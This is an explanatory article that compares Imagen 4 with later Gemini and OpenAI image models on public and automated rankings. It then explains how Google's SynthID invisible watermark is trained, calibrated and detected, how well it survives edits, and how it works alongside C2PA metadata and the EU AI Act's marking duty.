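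Imagen 4 ranked much higher when it was new. In 2025, Artificial Analysis placed the June preview of Imagen 4 third for general and photorealistic images and the Ultra preview fourth. By autumn 2026, Ultra was 44th of 165 models on the main board and the standard version was 96th, mostly because companies had released many better models.

The next table compares Imagen 4 with the Gemini models that replaced it and with OpenAI's models, and adds two more sources. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces the February 2026 ranking from LMArena, another site where the public votes on pairs of pictures. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) tests whether models can compose complicated scenes and work out what a prompt implies. Scores are comparable only within a column.

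| Model | Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 | LMArena, February 2026 | *Easier Painting Than Thinking* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 910 | – | 70.0 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 997 | 1,149 | 76.1 |
| Nano Banana | 986 | 1,157 | 75.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,100 | 1,233 | 85.0 |
| GPT Image 1 | 1,010 | – | 72.6 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,105 | 1,248 | 78.2 |

Imagen 4 Ultra and the first Nano Banana were about equally good. The gaps between them are small, and their order changes from column to column. Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 beat Ultra in all three columns. OpenAI extended its lead with GPT Image 2.5, whose stronger version topped the Artificial Analysis board with a score of 1,195. At that score, it would be expected to win about 76% of comparisons with Ultra.

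Rankings differ on how Imagen 4 compares with GPT Image 1, which OpenAI released shortly before it. Artificial Analysis puts GPT Image 1 slightly ahead of Ultra and 100 points ahead of standard Imagen 4. But CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, a copy of another 2026 LMArena ranking, scores Ultra at 1,147, standard Imagen 4 at 1,133 and GPT Image 1 at 1,115. The two sites use different prompts and voters, and Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's model at its high-quality setting. Ultra and GPT Image 1 appear to be close competitors, but the evidence doesn't show which was better.

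Two tests that use AI models as judges give extreme and opposite results. On *UniGenBench++* (2025), judged by Google's Gemini 2.5, Imagen 4 Ultra scored 91.65, ahead of Nano Banana (87.29) and just behind Nano Banana Pro (92.72). Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that such scores inherit Gemini's preferences. This matters particularly for Imagen because Gemini models wrote many of its training captions.

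Li and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes competing image models, and they trained their own judging model on the ratings of 80 art-school graduates. Imagen 4 Ultra ranked 13th and standard Imagen 4 15th of 18 models, behind every Gemini and OpenAI model in the test. Alibaba's best model came fifth. Those rankings used Chinese prompts, which Imagen 4 supported only in preview on Google Cloud. Both Imagen models stayed in the bottom group with English prompts, so language does not explain the result.

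The public votes are better evidence of which pictures people like than either automated judge. They suggest that a customer who moved from Imagen 4 Ultra to the first Nano Banana would have noticed little difference in overall quality. Based on the vote scores, people would prefer Nano Banana Pro's picture to Imagen 4 Ultra's a little over 60% of the time.

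## SynthID: how the invisible watermark works and what it can show

Google introduced SynthID on 29 August 2023, in a trial for a limited number of Vertex AI customers who used Imagen. It adds an invisible watermark to a generated picture by altering the pixels very slightly, and a matching detector can recognise the alteration later. A detected watermark is good evidence that AI tools from Google or one of its partners generated or edited the picture. If the detector finds no watermark, the picture may still be AI-generated, because many AI-generated pictures never had one.

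Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, explained that anyone can crop out a visible stamp in the corner of a picture, and that resizing could destroy some earlier invisible watermarks. Their detector returned one of three results: detected, not detected or possibly detected. They advised users to treat "possibly detected" images with caution, and warned that SynthID "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

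Google published a detailed account two years later. *SYNTHID-IMAGE* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames and was used on all of Google's AI-generated imagery.

### How the watermark works

SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder takes the finished picture and returns a copy with small changes to its pixels. A decoder gives any picture a score, which is higher if the picture appears to carry the watermark. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt, which people checking an image they found online rarely have.

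Google trains the two networks together. The encoder marks an image, and software then edits both the marked copy and the unmarked original, for example by cropping, compressing or filtering them. The decoder has to classify each one correctly. In symbols, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

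where x is the original image, f(x) is the marked copy and τ is a randomly chosen edit. The decoder should answer +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The left-hand term penalises missed marks and the right-hand term penalises false alarms. The function d measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In other words, the networks have to find changes that the decoder can still recognise after editing but that people can't see.

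Training must include the edits, because otherwise the encoder could hide the mark in fine detail that saving the picture as a JPEG would erase.

The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify which model or customer produced the image. The encoder then takes the image and the payload as input, and the decoder has to recover every bit. Google treats detecting the mark and reading the payload as separate tasks, so the decoder can recognise a marked image even if editing has damaged some of the bits.

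Invisibility, robustness and payload size trade off against one another. Raising ε allows stronger changes, which survive heavier editing but are easier to see. A longer payload has to fit into the same small changes, so editing is more likely to destroy part of it. Slight pixel changes are also easier to see in a flat-coloured logo or a black-and-white photograph than in a picture of a forest. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked.

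### Turning a score into an answer

The decoder's score only becomes useful once Google decides how high it must be to count as a detection. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the score with those of a calibration set, a collection of images already known to be marked or unmarked. For the unmarked images, they calculate

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

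where n is the number of unmarked images in the set. Suppose there are 9,999 of them and four score at least as high as the picture being checked. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the system flags only pictures with a p of 0.001 or less, it should wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in a thousand. This holds only if the calibration set resembles the pictures that people actually check.

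The system makes a similar comparison with the marked images. If the two comparisons are inconclusive, it can report the result as uncertain.

### Why Google marks pictures after generation

Google chose to have SynthID mark finished pictures because it wanted one system for all its current and future models. The same encoder could mark pictures from Imagen and from the Gemini models that replaced it. Some other watermarking methods work during generation, for example by controlling the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. A method built into a particular model might need a new detector whenever Google changed that model.

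Google also expected to run the detector far more often than the encoder, because search engines and social networks might eventually check most of the images they handle. Some detectors for marks made during generation have to run the diffusion process backwards, which takes much more computation.

SynthID's main drawback is that it has to change the picture. Some watermarking methods that work during generation cause no measurable loss of quality, although they can make a model's pictures less varied. Marking a finished image also adds a delay, which Google aims to keep below a tenth of the time needed to generate the picture.

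Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures that people have already downloaded, so any weakness from an old version of the encoder remains in those pictures. Imagen has been retired, but its pictures are still in circulation, and detectors must continue to recognise their watermarks.

### How well the mark survives editing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It hides a 136-bit payload in a 512 × 512-pixel image. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and 30 kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, compression, colour filters and added text.

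They measured each detector's true positive rate (the share of marked images it flags) and false positive rate (the share of unmarked images it wrongly flags). They set each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate averaged 0.1% across the strongest version of every edit. The next table gives the true positive rates for SynthID-O and two rivals: Meta's Watermark Anything (WAM), which came second overall, and StegaStamp, an older research method whose figures are approximate.

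| Edits to marked photographs | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 72.5% |
| Crops, rotations and other spatial edits, random strength | 99.98% | 84.34% | 25.5% |
| All 30, maximum strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | 66.7% |
| Added noise, maximum strength | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Several edits combined, maximum strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27.5% |

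SynthID-O's advantage was greatest when the researchers combined several edits at full strength. This is useful because a picture that spreads online may be cropped and compressed several times. On simpler changes such as added noise, some rivals did just as well.

However, Google chose the edits and had designed SynthID to withstand that kind. The rivals' developers had trained for other sets of edits, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. When Google repeated the test at other image sizes, SynthID-O still led by more than 10 percentage points.

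Editing damaged the payload more than it affected detection. With edits of random strength, the decoder read 99.59% of the 136 bits correctly, an average of about one wrong bit for every two images. Under the strongest combined edits, accuracy fell to 89.46%, or about 14 wrong bits per image. The researchers did not use error correction, which stores information redundantly so that some mistakes can be repaired.

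Google has not published comparable figures for the version of SynthID in its own products. The results show what the method can achieve, but they are not error rates for Imagen images.

### Can people see it?

For the human test, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures with Imagen 2, in 25 categories such as logos, pixel art and historic photographs. Raters saw either the marked or the unmarked version of a picture and looked for visual flaws. For each watermarking method, the researchers collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. They also included ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who spotted fewer than 70% of them.

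Generated pictures can have flaws even without a watermark, so the important measure is how much more often raters found flaws in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. An increase of 5 percentage points means the watermark added visible flaws to at least 5% of the pictures. SynthID-O had the smallest increase of the methods tested. StegaStamp had the largest, so its perfect score on added noise came with lower picture quality.

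Google's team used a harder test during development. Members compared the marked and unmarked versions side by side, could zoom in, and tried to identify the marked one. The target was a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. The team had learned what earlier versions of the mark looked like, so ordinary users would probably find it even harder to spot.

### How much to trust a detected mark

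Even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms if few of the images it checks are marked. Suppose a website checks a million images and 1% of them, or 10,000, carry the mark. At SynthID-O's rates, the detector would correctly flag about 9,998. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 990,000, or 990 images, so about 91% of its flags would be correct.

That percentage depends heavily on how common marked images are. If 0.1% of the million carried the mark, there would be about 1,000 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so about half the flags would be right. If half the images were marked, 99.9% of flags would be right.

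WAM detects fewer marks than SynthID-O, but its flags are almost as reliable. If 1% of images were marked, about 90% of WAM's flags would be right. In a million images, WAM would miss 938 marked ones and SynthID-O would miss two. To make flags more reliable, Google would need to reduce false alarms. A false positive rate of 0.01% would produce only 99 false alarms, and 99% of flags would be right if the detector still found nearly every mark.

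Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. This may be true if Google's products use a stricter threshold than the published test, but Google has not disclosed that threshold.

OpenAI, which now also uses SynthID, says a genuine mark doesn't show how much of an image the company's tools generated or edited. A real photograph with a small AI edit can carry one. The mark also doesn't identify who made an image or show whether the image is misleading.

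### Why a missing mark proves nothing

In the 2023 trial, Google labeled images with no detected watermark as unlikely to come from Imagen. Even if that label was correct, another company's model could have made the image. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) notes that most openly available image generators still don't use SynthID.

An image from a participating company may also lack a detectable mark. The company may have generated it before adopting SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Developers using Imagen could also turn the watermark off, according to Google's migration guide, although the researchers state that SynthID marks all of Google's AI imagery. OpenAI's checking tool therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds nothing.

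Gowal and colleagues concede that determined attackers may be able to remove or forge a mark, and that Google can only make this more difficult and expensive. They also acknowledge that watermarking won't solve misinformation, impersonation or copyright disputes without other tools and cooperation between companies and governments. The technical problems they list include how to handle material that is only partly AI-generated.

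### What C2PA metadata adds

C2PA is an industry standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. Each record, often shown to users as Content Credentials, has a cryptographic signature that lets software check who issued it. A record can state which tool made a picture and when, which is more detail than a watermark usually provides. Camera makers and news organisations also use the standard, so it can support a claim that a photograph is real or that an image is artificial.

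C2PA metadata is easy to lose, however. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without it, and some websites remove it when users upload pictures. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both C2PA and SynthID. SynthID may survive when the metadata is lost, while intact metadata supplies the details.

### Wider use in 2026

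OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API on 19 May 2026. The API versions of two older image models, GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 1.5, are exempt because OpenAI plans to withdraw them soon.

In August Google made its visible watermarks optional. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the invisible watermark would remain. Viewers are therefore less likely to recognise an AI image by looking at it, so they depend more on access to a detector.

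*SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a website for detecting the watermark in May 2025, but Google restricted it to selected testers. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a new version to everyone at synthid.com. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and can upload images, video or audio. The detector can also highlight the parts of an image that carry the watermark, which helps when someone has edited only part of a picture with AI.

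The website can also check material from companies other than Google. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as partners whose marks the site can detect, and OpenAI's own announcement confirms its participation. *Google SynthID* also says Apple will follow "soon", but Apple had not yet adopted the watermark when the site opened.

Other checking tools have a narrower range, and users could easily misread their results. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app looks for SynthID marks only from Google's models. OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's marks. Gemini's watermark check could therefore miss an image made with ChatGPT, although Gemini might still identify it from its Content Credentials.

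Google's reported totals of items marked with SynthID have risen quickly. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) gives more than 10 billion items in May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. By October 2026 the total had passed 180 billion, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). These figures show how widely companies apply the watermark, but not how many marks remain detectable after people share and edit the files.

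### The legal duty to mark AI content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a way that software can detect. Google signed the EU's code of practice on this duty in July 2026. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented SynthID and C2PA as part of Google's transparency work, but warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

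OpenAI also signed the code. The company tells customers that watermarks and metadata do not replace any visible label the law may require, so a business that publishes a marked image may still have to tell viewers that AI made it.
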